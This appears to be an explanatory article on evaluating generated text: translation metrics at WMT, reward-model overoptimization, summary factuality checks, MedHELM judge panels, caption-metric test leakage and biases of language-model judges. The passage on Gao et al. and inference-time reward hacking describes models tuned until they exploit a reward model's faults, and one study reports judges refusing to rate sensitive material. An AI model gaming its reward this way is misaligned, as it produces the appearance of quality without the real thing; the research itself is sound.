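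The organisers suggest that the choice of reward may explain the discrepancy. They note similar falls for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or reranking. For English to Japanese, In2x, which uses MBR decoding, fell from 2nd among the machine systems to 12th, while Mistral Medium, a general language model, rose from 10th to 3rd. But Algharb, which uses both MBR decoding and reference-free metrics, rose from 7th to 2nd. The systems also differ in size, training data and base model, so we can't tell from the rankings alone how much of any move is due to tuning.

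In some cases, the separate scores are more informative than their average. For English to Czech, xCOMET gave its second-highest score to Laniqo, a system that uses MBR decoding and quality estimation. The GPT-4.1 judge gave Laniqo the lowest score of any system that people later rated, and the raters put it 17th of 19 machine systems.

The automatic ranking also determined which systems people would rate. The organisers took the eight best among the smaller, openly licensed systems and filled the remaining places in order of automatic score. For Egyptian Arabic, Command A, a language model from Cohere, took the last of those places. The raters scored it second among all the machine systems. If it had ranked one place lower, nobody would have rated it, and its automatic rank would have been its official result.

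The organisers dropped this selection for 2026. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that every system would receive human evaluation, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics", though WMT reserved the right to leave out only obviously bad outliers.

### When tuning helps and when it stops helping

Tuning to a metric often produces better translations. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred the output of metric-guided decoding to ordinary decoding. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) trained a multilingual model to favour whichever of its own translations a quality estimation model scored higher. Human evaluation confirmed the improvement, which would be unlikely if the model had only learned to exploit the metric's faults.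 Translation also improved in languages left out of this training.

WMT's 2025 results allow a rough before-and-after comparison, because people rated both the standard Command A and a version that Cohere had adapted for the task by adding preference training, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. The table compares the two in six language pairs. In the automatic ranking, 1 is the best possible value.

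| Language pair | Automatic rank value, standard | Automatic rank value, adapted | Human score, standard | Human score, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

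The automatic score improved in all six pairs. Human scores rose in four, most for Czech, but fell slightly for Czech to German and sharply for Egyptian Arabic. The size of the automatic gain did not predict whether human scores would rise or fall. The automatic gain for Arabic was 4.5, larger than for Ukrainian or for either pair with Czech as the source.

The Arabic result probably has to do with dialect, since systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. CometKiwi has no input that specifies the variety. With the adaptation, its score for Command A rose from 0.533 to 0.621, and xCOMET's rose from 0.238 to 0.311. The score from the GPT-4.1 judge, whose prompt named the target language, fell from 80.0 to 75.4. If the candidates include both varieties, choosing with a metric that favours the wrong one makes the system worse at its task, even if the metric is accurate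 in every other respect.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* similarly found that the effect of reranking differed between languages. Raters confirmed that it improved translations from English to Japanese. With Icelandic, the paper's low-resource case, reranking could reduce quality, which the paper attributes to blind spots in the metric.

The amount of tuning also matters, and research on the reward models used to train chatbots has measured its effect more closely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on the labels it produced. Language models were then tuned to the smaller reward models while the large one's score was tracked. The strength of tuning was measured by d, the square root of the KL divergence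 between the tuned model's output distribution and the original's. When the system picked the best of n answers, the gain in the large model's score followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the data. This gain peaks at d = α/(2β), returns to zero at twice that distance, and then turns negative. For best-of-n selection, d² is at most about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles d, from 1.2 to 2.4. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and its gains followed a different curve, d(α − β ln d), which also peaks and declines. Larger reward models and more training data allowed more tuning before quality fell. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies the same rise and fall in selection among candidates and proposes a method for finding the strength of selection at which true quality peaks.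 Finding that point requires some measure of true quality besides the reward model's own score, which keeps rising after the peak.

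## Summaries, image captions and the metrics used in HELM

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns translation, where the source text determines most of what a good output must contain. Writers of summaries, stories and image captions have more choice, so raters have more to disagree about and a single reference covers a smaller share of the good outputs.

HELM, the Stanford benchmark suite, uses both formulas and trained models to score output. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang et al., 2022) defines 16 core scenarios, each with a task, a subject area and a language, and seven categories of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The suite covers 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric category. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a count of right answers. Toxicity and the faithfulness of a summary to its source are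 harder to count, so HELM scores them with trained models. It reports these scores alongside the counts, although the errors in them can grow when a new language model's writing is unlike the scorers' training data.

### News summaries and their references

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scores with human ratings of summaries. HELM's first author, Percy Liang, also worked on this study, which collected summaries from 18 language model set-ups, using 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, a collection of BBC articles. Three crowd workers rated each summary for faithfulness (yes or no) and for coherence and relevance (1 to 5). The table gives the system-level Kendall correlations between the automatic scores and these ratings. ROUGE-L is a surface metric based on the longest series of words that a summary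 and its reference share in the same order.

| Metric | CNN: faithfulness | CNN: coherence | CNN: relevance | XSum: faithfulness | XSum: coherence | XSum: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.70 | −0.23 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| BLEURT | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.81 | −0.08 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

BLEURT was trained on ratings of translations, but it still beat the other two in five of the six columns on this new task. Its 0.81 for relevance overstates how well it works, though, because two of the 18 set-ups scored below 2 out of 5 and 14 scored above 4, which makes many of the comparisons easy.

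On XSum, all three metrics failed to track faithfulness, probably because of the references. XSum uses the bold opening of a BBC article as the reference summary and removes it from the article, so the reference can contain names and figures that appear nowhere in the remaining text. Raters judged only 37% of these references faithful, compared with 57% of summaries from Pegasus, a model fine-tuned on such references, and 97% of those from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. A metric that rewards resemblance to the references will tend to score Pegasus higher than the GPT-3 model.

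Zhang and colleagues then paid freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each collection, and recalculated ROUGE-L for XSum with these summaries as the references. Its correlation with faithfulness went from negative to clearly positive. The formula had not changed, so the old references must have caused much of the failure. BLEURT would probably have improved too, but the team tried only ROUGE-L.

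Better references don't resolve disagreement between the people judging the summaries. Six people compared the freelancers' summaries with the GPT-3 model's, and overall they liked both equally. But their agreement on individual pairs was barely above chance (a Krippendorff's α of 0.07), because some consistently preferred the model's summaries and others the freelancers'. A metric trained on the average of their choices would score most pairs as nearly tied, which wouldn't match the preferences of any of the six.

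Stories are even more open-ended. Guan and Huang (2020), in *UNION*, fine-tuned BLEURT on a few hundred rated stories from one of two collections and tested it on the other. Its Pearson correlations with human ratings were 0.13 and 0.16 in the two directions, compared with 0.23 and 0.22 when the training and test stories came from the same collection. BLEURT was weak even within a single collection, presumably because a good story need not resemble the reference. Their own metric, UNION, uses no reference and learns to tell human stories from copies with repeated, shuffled or contradictory sentences. Its correlation was 0.37 within each collection, but fell to 0.20 and 0.29 when it was trained on one and tested on the other.

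### Checking a summary against its source

A factual-consistency metric compares the summary with the article, so it needs no reference summary. SummaC uses a common design, in which a model trained to recognise entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) checks whether the article supports each sentence of the summary. QAFactEval turns the summary into questions and answers them from the source. If a summary of a hospital record gives the patient's dose as 5 mg a day, the program generates a question about the dose, finds "10 mg" in the record and lowers the score. DAE checks the grammatical relations between words rather than whole sentences.

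*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tests whether such metrics remain accurate on summaries from newer systems. Its benchmark, AggreFact, combines nine sets of human labels for summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and groups the summaries by the type of system that wrote them. Systems in the oldest group mostly predate the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and those in the newest group are fine-tuned models such as BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of faithful summaries accepted and the percentage of unfaithful ones rejected. Guessing gives 50%.

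| Metric | CNN, oldest systems | CNN, newest systems | XSum, oldest systems | XSum, newest systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| ChatGPT, asked yes or no | 74.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 59.4 | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the metrics' accuracy was about 10 points lower on average for summaries from the newest systems than for those from the oldest, and QAFactEval fell from first place to fifth. Tang and colleagues think the old systems made cruder mistakes, such as repeating themselves, that were easier to catch. About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries came from the oldest group, so a single overall score would mostly have measured how well the metrics found errors that newer systems had stopped making.

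There was no such decline on XSum, where most of the metrics did slightly better on the newest systems, so newer output isn't always harder to check. The age of the systems may not explain the whole drop on CNN/DailyMail, because the nine sets of labels come from different raters with different instructions. The team also found 100 summaries that two of the projects had labelled differently, and settled these cases by hand.

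The results also depend on the cut-off score used to decide whether a summary is accurate. The figures above use a separate cut-off for each set of labels and each group of systems. With one cut-off per collection for all the newest systems, SummaC-Conv's accuracy on CNN/DailyMail dropped to 61.0% and QuestEval's rose to 70.2%, which reversed their order. Every metric needed a higher cut-off for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum. XSum's summaries paraphrase more, and the metrics score them lower even when they are correct. A hospital that used a cut-off chosen on news stories could reject accurate summaries of patient records or accept inaccurate ones.

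Training data can cause a similar mismatch. Developers often train these metrics on errors that a program has inserted into correct summaries. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that simple artificial errors did not resemble those systems made on XSum, and that human labels marking the exact errors were more useful for training. DAE's results fit this. It was trained on human labels of XSum summaries, and it was the best metric on the newest XSum systems but the weakest of the six in the table on the newest CNN/DailyMail systems.

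AggreFact contains no summaries by general language models, and Tang and colleagues recommended adding some. Its ChatGPT results are also out of date, and they varied a lot with the wording of the prompt.

### MedHELM's panel of judges

Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* describes MedHELM, a later version of HELM for medical tasks such as writing visit notes and answering patients' questions. For free-text answers, MedHELM replaces the older metrics with a panel of language-model judges. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 each rate an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the answer's score is the mean of the nine ratings.

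*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) checked the panel's ratings against those of 20 clinicians, who rated 56 answers on the same scales. The table gives intraclass correlations, which measure agreement, with 1 being perfect.

| Compared with clinicians | All 56 answers | 31 visit notes | 25 answers to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of judges | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
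| ROUGE-L | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Other clinicians | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The later journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), concludes from the first column that the panel agreed with clinicians more closely than the automatic metrics did, and more closely than the clinicians agreed with each other. The data are too limited to support this, since the panel's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69 and BERTScore's from 0.05 to 0.67. The panel also scored below the clinicians and ROUGE-L on visit notes, and below BERTScore on patients' questions.

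The panel also had an easier test than the clinicians. Bedi and colleagues compared it with the average of at least two clinicians, which is easier to agree with, but compared the clinicians with one another one at a time. For two sets of standardised scores with correlation r, this intraclass correlation equals 2r/(1 + r), so the clinicians' 0.43 corresponds to an r of about 0.27. If every pair of clinicians correlates at 0.27, a third clinician's correlation with the average of two others should be

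0.27 / √((1 + 0.27)/2) ≈ 0.34

That corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.5, so one more clinician working under the same conditions as the panel would probably have matched or exceeded the panel's 0.47.

Changing the panel's members made little difference. The seven three-judge panels that the team tried gave scores with average correlations above 0.85, and they agreed on the best and worst models for 12 of 13 data sets. This agreement is evidence of reliability but not of validity, since the judges could share a mistake. All three judges were also among the nine models under evaluation.

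Narrower questions may suit such panels better. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) reports a test in which ten language models decided whether particular facts were present in a clinical summary, and their decisions were compared with the majority vote of seven physicians. For summaries from one system, the panel's agreement with that vote was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a single physician's was 0.67. The intervals overlap here too (0.66 to 0.92 and 0.49 to 0.83), but this result gives better reason to trust a panel than MedHELM's does, at least for a hospital that can list in advance the facts a summary must contain.

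### Caption metrics and repeated test samples

Polos, DENEB and Pearl are learned metrics for image captioning. They predict the human rating of a caption from features that existing encoders extract from the image and the caption. Polos came with a collection of ratings called Polaris, DENEB with one called Nebula, and Pearl with one called Spica. Researchers often test a metric on another metric's collection, which looks like a demanding test of whether the metric generalises.

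Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* that the collections overlap. They compared the captions word for word, and the images pixel by pixel because the same picture often had different file names.

| Training set | Metric trained on it | Share of Polaris test set included | Share of Nebula test set included | Share of Spica test set included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
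| Polaris | Polos | 0% | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula | DENEB | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Spica | Pearl | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

Spica's training set contains 17,856 of the 26,122 individual ratings (68%) in the Polaris test set. These ratings belong to 32% of the test set's image-caption pairs, mostly pairs that several people rated. The ratings were copied along with the images and captions, and the average rating is identical in both sets for 96.7% of these pairs.

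This overlap can make a poor metric look good. A test on new captions shows whether the metric has learned something about captions in general, but a metric trained on the test captions and their ratings can do well by reproducing memorised ratings. It can even reproduce a rater's random errors, which no metric could predict for new captions, and so exceed the limit that noisy ratings normally place on the correlation. The correlation alone does not show whether the metric memorised the ratings or can rate new captions well. The test set also carries the name of a different collection, which readers take as evidence that the metric works on unfamiliar material.

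None of the papers that introduced the metrics tested its own metric on a set that its training data substantially contained. The overlap becomes a problem when later papers compare metrics across collections. To measure its effect, Zhang, Li and colleagues retrained the metrics without any sample that appeared in a test set. The table shows Kendall correlations with human ratings.

| Metric | Test set | Trained with the duplicates | Trained without them |
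|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Polaris | 0.613 | 0.576 |
| DENEB | Polaris | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Polos | Spica | 0.631 | 0.606 |
| Polos | Nebula | 0.543 | 0.526 |

Removing any training data can weaken a model, so a lower correlation doesn't prove that the model had memorised anything. The team therefore compared results on different parts of the Polaris test set. The duplicates raised Pearl's correlation by 0.065 on the duplicated samples, but by only 0.012 on images absent from its training data. As a control, the team removed the same amount of similar training data but left the duplicates in, and Pearl kept its advantage on the duplicated samples. That advantage also grew with each pass through the training data, from 0.025 after the first to 0.104 after the fifth, while results on the other samples hardly changed. Memorisation explains this pattern much better than a general loss of training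 data does.

DENEB's training set contained half of the Polaris test ratings, yet its extra gain on duplicates was too small to distinguish from zero. One reason is that Nebula keeps one average rating per pair, while Spica keeps every rating as a separate example, so each duplicated pair appeared about 6.4 times per pass in Pearl's training. The gain also depends on the type of model. With Spica's duplicates, a simple linear model gained 0.021 on the repeated samples and a three-layer neural network gained 0.084. A large overlap is therefore a reason to retrain and compare, but its size doesn't measure how much a published score is inflated.

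Rigel is a vision-language model fine-tuned on Spica. Its training code is not public, so nobody outside its development team can retrain it. An indirect comparison found no inflation, but it could have missed inflation of a few hundredths.

### Ranking 33 caption metrics again

The correlations have another weakness. About a quarter of the ratings in each of the three test sets are the lowest possible score, mostly for captions that belong to a different picture. The Kendall correlation combines the ability to spot these with the ability to rank the rest:

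τ = w₁(2A − 1) + w₂τ′

A is the probability that the metric scores a better-rated caption above one with the lowest rating, and τ′ is the correlation among the better-rated captions alone. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend only on the make-up of the test set. For the best metric on Polaris, w₁ is 0.45, A is 0.967, w₂ is 0.55 and τ′ is 0.334. The two terms are 0.42 and 0.18, so spotting mismatched captions accounts for 70% of the total correlation of 0.60.

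On Polaris and Spica, the captions whose only rating was the lowest are easy to detect. A program that compared a caption's text with the references, without using the picture, could pick out nearly all of them. Modern metrics have almost the same A but differ widely in τ′, which matters more to anyone choosing between two reasonable captions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues then ranked 33 metrics, using only versions whose training data did not contain the test samples. Where a metric had no such version, they listed it without a rank. Pearl came twelfth on Polaris but would have come first with the duplicates. Polos came tenth on Spica instead of second. Open vision-language models took the top three places on all three newer test sets. These models were prompted as judges and given the reference captions, but were not trained on caption ratings. On Nebula, the smallest set, their lead was too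 narrow to separate them from several other metrics. Rigel came first on the three older benchmarks. Its training data contains almost none of their rated captions, but it does contain the images for nearly half of the samples in one of them, Composite.

Ridge regression, a basic linear method, came fourth on each of the three newer sets when applied to the features of a recent image encoder. It scored higher than Polos, DENEB and Pearl on all three, though some of the differences could be due to chance. With Polos's older encoder, it performed about as well as Polos. Much of these learned metrics' performance on the newer sets therefore seems to come from the encoder and not from the more elaborate model built on top of it.

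The researchers warn that learned metrics for translation and summaries could have the same problem, though they did not check any. Translation metrics are certainly exposed to it, because WMT gives developers the ratings from its earlier campaigns as training data. A recent translation metric tested on the 2022 WMT ratings may have been trained on those same ratings.

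## Language models prompted as judges

COMET and Polos learn their criteria from human ratings, so changing those criteria means collecting new ratings. With a language-model judge, the user writes the criteria into a prompt. The hospital could tell a judge to give the lowest score to any instruction with a wrong dose and to ignore stiff phrasing, without any rated examples. If the nurses later decided that the order of wound-care steps mattered too, they could add a line to the prompt.

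The judge itself can also change. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, warn that companies may retrain or retire closed models at any time, after which nobody can repeat the evaluation. Even with a fixed version and the sampling temperature at 0, the setting meant to make output repeatable, one of the judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) changed about 2.9% of its verdicts when rerun. The same system won overall in all ten runs, but it was clearly the stronger of the two, and the changes could matter more with closely matched systems.

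### Scores, choices and checklists

A judge can score each text separately, choose the better of two, or go through a checklist of requirements. Scoring ten systems on 100 texts takes 1,000 judgments, while comparing every pair of systems in both orders takes 9,000. Scores also allow a cut-off for acceptable quality. Choosing between two texts can separate ones that would get the same score, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. With a checklist, the judge answers narrower questions, such as whether the dose is right, but misses any fault that nobody listed.

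Some prompts combine these forms. In *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of image generators, Gemini 3 Pro gives each picture three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for following the rules in the request, keeping the required objects intact and visual quality. People wrote hints for each test case, specifying what a correct picture must contain. The overall score weights the three scores at 60%, 35% and 5%. People chose these weights, as they did the MQM error weights, and different weights could produce a different ranking.

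The order of the options in a prompt might influence a score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) checks for this by rearranging the scoring scale so that each score appears equally often in each position.

### Agreement by task, criterion and language

JUDGE-BENCH, which Bavaresco and colleagues assembled from 20 existing sets of human ratings, is the broadest early comparison of language model judges with people. They gave 11 language models the raters' original instructions where these were available. The table shows GPT-4o's rank correlations with human ratings on some of the tasks with graded scales. The last column shows the correlation between a single human rater's scores and the raters' combined scores.

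| Task | GPT-4o | Single human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in solving maths problems | 0.82 | – |
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English-to-German translation, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Conversation (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Conversation (Persona Chat) | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The human figures for recipes and conversation are similar, so difficulty for people doesn't explain the pattern. Results differed between years even for the same language pair. GPT-4o's correlation with WMT's 2023 ratings of English-to-German translations was 0.22.

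On tasks where raters chose categories, GPT-4o's agreement with them ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for judging which of two answers followed an instruction better to −0.24 for judging the safety of conversations. Models often refused to judge sensitive material, and the researchers replaced invalid answers with random ones. Random answers pull kappa towards 0, so they can't explain a negative value.

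GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were the best judges of grammatical acceptability and verbosity, two Mixtral models were the best judges of coherence and consistency, and none of the models was good at judging how engaging a text was. On graded scales, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, but the two groups also rated different kinds of material. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the figures are out of date as a measure of how well models can judge.

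*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar contrast between evaluation criteria with a newer model. It tests AI agents on writing meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. GPT-5.5 extracts each report's conclusion and its criteria for including studies, and a program compares them with those of the published meta-analysis. Eight annotators compared 90 pairs of reports to check this evaluation.

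| Which report is closer to the published article on | Two people agree | Evaluator and a person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the conclusion | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| Criteria for excluding studies | about 76% | 68.1% |
| Criteria for including studies | about 76% | 61.3% |

The direction is the easiest of the three to check because it can only be positive, negative or mixed. Ties don't count for the other two, so guessing would give about 50%, and 61.3% is not far above that. The 61.3% reflects the whole procedure rather than GPT-5.5's judgement alone, because GPT-5.5 only extracts the criteria. A separate model then turns them into vectors and measures their similarity, and two criteria that differ only in an age limit could have very similar vectors. Xie and colleagues use the direction score for close comparisons of systems and treat the inclusion score as merely descriptive.

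The language of the text matters too. WMT's 2025 multilingual instruction task (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*) collected human ratings to test judges on answers to open-ended questions in 10 languages and on summaries of customer reviews in 14. The judges received the same instructions as the raters and scored each criterion separately from 1 to 7. They scored answers on instruction following, naturalness and coherence, and summaries on faithfulness, coverage, naturalness and coherence. No team submitted a valid system, so the organisers ran 20 popular models. They report large differences between tasks and languages, and list the reliability of evaluation among the remaining problems.

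A judge also needs to be consistent across languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages. Agreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages averaged a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a company uses a judge to compare the quality of its Vietnamese and Spanish texts, a difference in scores could therefore reflect the judge's inconsistency.

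How much the choice of judge appears to matter also depends on the benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, which is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH.

### Position, length and model family

If a judge compares two answers on their merits, swapping their order should not change the winner. *Reliability without Validity* measures position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the first-shown answer. This bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Among newer reasoning models, it was 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but at least 0.05 for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

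*BayesJudge* (2026) found a much stronger effect in some judges on SummEval, a collection of expert ratings of news summaries. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the order of the summaries affected the verdict in 908 comparisons. The judge chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the order affected the verdict in 142 comparisons, and the judge chose the second summary in 68 and the first in 38.

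A model's position bias can change direction from one test to another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary on SummEval, by 273 cases to 27, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first-shown answer on 21 of 29 questions. Correcting for position therefore requires running both orders on the texts being judged, because a correction estimated on other texts could make the bias worse.

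Running both orders also shows how much of a judge's verdict could be due to position alone. Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first-shown answer with probability q. The two orders produce different winners if it picks the first-shown answer both times or the second-shown answer both times:

P(different winners) = q² + (1 − q)²

If a judge ignored the texts and chose a given position with probability q each time, swapping the order of a pair would change the winner with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 0.5. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which used judges from four families of open models, 55.4% of all pairs changed winner when the order changed. For the Gemma judge the figure was 78.8%, which corresponds to q ≈ 0.88. The Llama and Qwen judges were below 50%, so ordinary inconsistency could explain their reversals.

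The study mainly tests whether judges favour models from their own family. A Gemma judge disagreed with a panel balanced across families on 58.3% of comparisons, but this is weak evidence of favouritism because most of its single-order choices followed the position of the answers. Combining both orders cancels the position effect but also dilutes any family preference. On pairs where both orders gave the same winner, the study's measure of family preference was 0.211, about three times the main estimate. Those pairs are not a random sample, so 0.211 isn't necessarily the better estimate for all pairs. It does show that a judge with a small average preference can have a larger one on the pairs it judges consistently. This is a concern whenever a judge grades models from its own family, as GPT-4o did in the plant-log experiment and all three judges did in MedHELM.

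*Reliability without Validity* correlates the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. A positive correlation could mean that the judge rewards padding or that the longer answers were more complete. One way to tell is to calculate the same correlation for human verdicts on the same pairs. Another is to add empty sentences to an answer and see whether the judge starts to prefer it.

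### Can the judge replace a rater?

An agreement figure alone doesn't tell a team whether it can use the judge in place of a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the judge with each human rater in turn:

1. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge rates them too.
2. For each item, leave out one person and measure how close that person's rating is to the others' ratings. Do the same for the judge. For numerical scores, closeness is the root mean squared difference, and for categories it is the share of the other raters who gave the same answer.
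3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person (ρ_judge) and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the cost of human rating.
5. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

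Suppose three nurses rate 100 pages. The judge is closer to the other two nurses than the first nurse is on 25 pages, she is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Then ρ_judge is 0.70 and ρ_person is 0.75. Calderon and colleagues use ε = 0.2 for experts, which gives

t = (0.75 − 0.70 − 0.20) / (0.74 / √100) ≈ −2.0

and a p-value of about 0.02. If the other two nurses' results are the same, the judge passes, although each nurse was closer than the judge more often than the reverse. With only 50 pages and the same proportions, it would fail. It would also fail with ε = 0.1, the value used for crowd workers.

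The allowance is larger for experts because their time costs more. That makes sense for a researcher with a fixed budget. But a hospital uses nurses as raters because mistakes are dangerous, and that is a reason to make the allowance smaller. Calderon and colleagues do suggest requiring the judge to beat more than half the raters when the stakes are high.

The test covered ten data sets and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the results depended heavily on the criterion. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed the test for colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. No model passed on SummEval as a whole when prompted without examples.

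The SummEval results also show a weakness in the test. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the human ratings, while those of Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, had a correlation of 0.12. Yet GPT-4o was at least as close to the other raters as the left-out person was on only 48% of items, compared with 62% for Mistral 7B. The test rewards giving the same number as the raters, so a judge that ranks summaries well but uses a shifted scale can lose to one that ranks them poorly. The paper attributes this result partly to unbalanced ratings. Adding four rated examples to the prompt helped GPT-4o-mini match the raters' use of the scale, and it then beat 77% of them on average in samples of 100 items. A team that needs only a ranking should therefore check how well a judge ranks texts before rejecting it for failing this test.

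### A retest with 2026 models

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, retested the idea on newer judges, with a version that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating. If R is the agreement among the three people (Krippendorff's α), the judge may lower it by at most

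0.1 × (1 − R)

The judge passes if its loss of agreement stays within this limit in at least about 95% of the samples. On SummEval, R is 0.60, so the limit allows agreement to fall to 0.56.

The table shows the average agreement with the judge's rating included, when the prompt told the judge to reason step by step.

| Data set | Three people | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
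| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Generated images (T2I-DPO) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Newer models are still not interchangeable as judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the SummEval ratings more consistent, while GPT-5.6 Terra's loss exceeded the limit. Across 18 judges and 20 data sets, 71 of 201 combinations passed. All the judges passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasion or loneliness.

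With each judge's best prompt, 95 combinations passed. This figure somewhat overstates the judges' success because each judge had up to five chances on the same data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, passed on 16 of 20 data sets with a single type of prompt, which included examples.

One data set can be used to check the test itself, because its pictures have known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Ratings of text quality have no such labels, but the result is good evidence that the test works when the raters are mostly right.

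A pass means much less when the raters hardly agree. In simulations, a judge giving random answers began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is 0.2 or above. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their data sets of preferences between generated outputs, although choosing between outputs is one of the most common uses of a judge. Low agreement may also mean that raters want different things. In another simulation, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, so a pass is weak evidence that the judge serves the smaller group.

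### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Raters can also appear to disagree because the question forces them to choose. Suppose nurses must say, yes or no, whether a patient will understand each of 100 pages. Sixty are clearly understandable, ten clearly are not, and either answer is defensible for the other 30. The nurses cautiously answer no on those 30. Judge A would sort the pages into the same three groups, but when forced to choose, it answers yes on the 30 debatable pages, so it agrees with the nurses on 70 pages. Judge B answers no on the debatable pages but gets 15 of the clear ones wrong, so it agrees with the nurses on 85.

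The hospital would pick judge B. If it had instead asked for every defensible answer, judge A would have matched the nurses on all 100 pages and judge B on at most 85.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that no analysis of forced answers alone can rule out this mistake, because many sets of acceptable answers could have produced the same forced answers. They tested judges on possibly toxic comments, where cultural context can make both answers reasonable. The judge chosen by common methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their approach.

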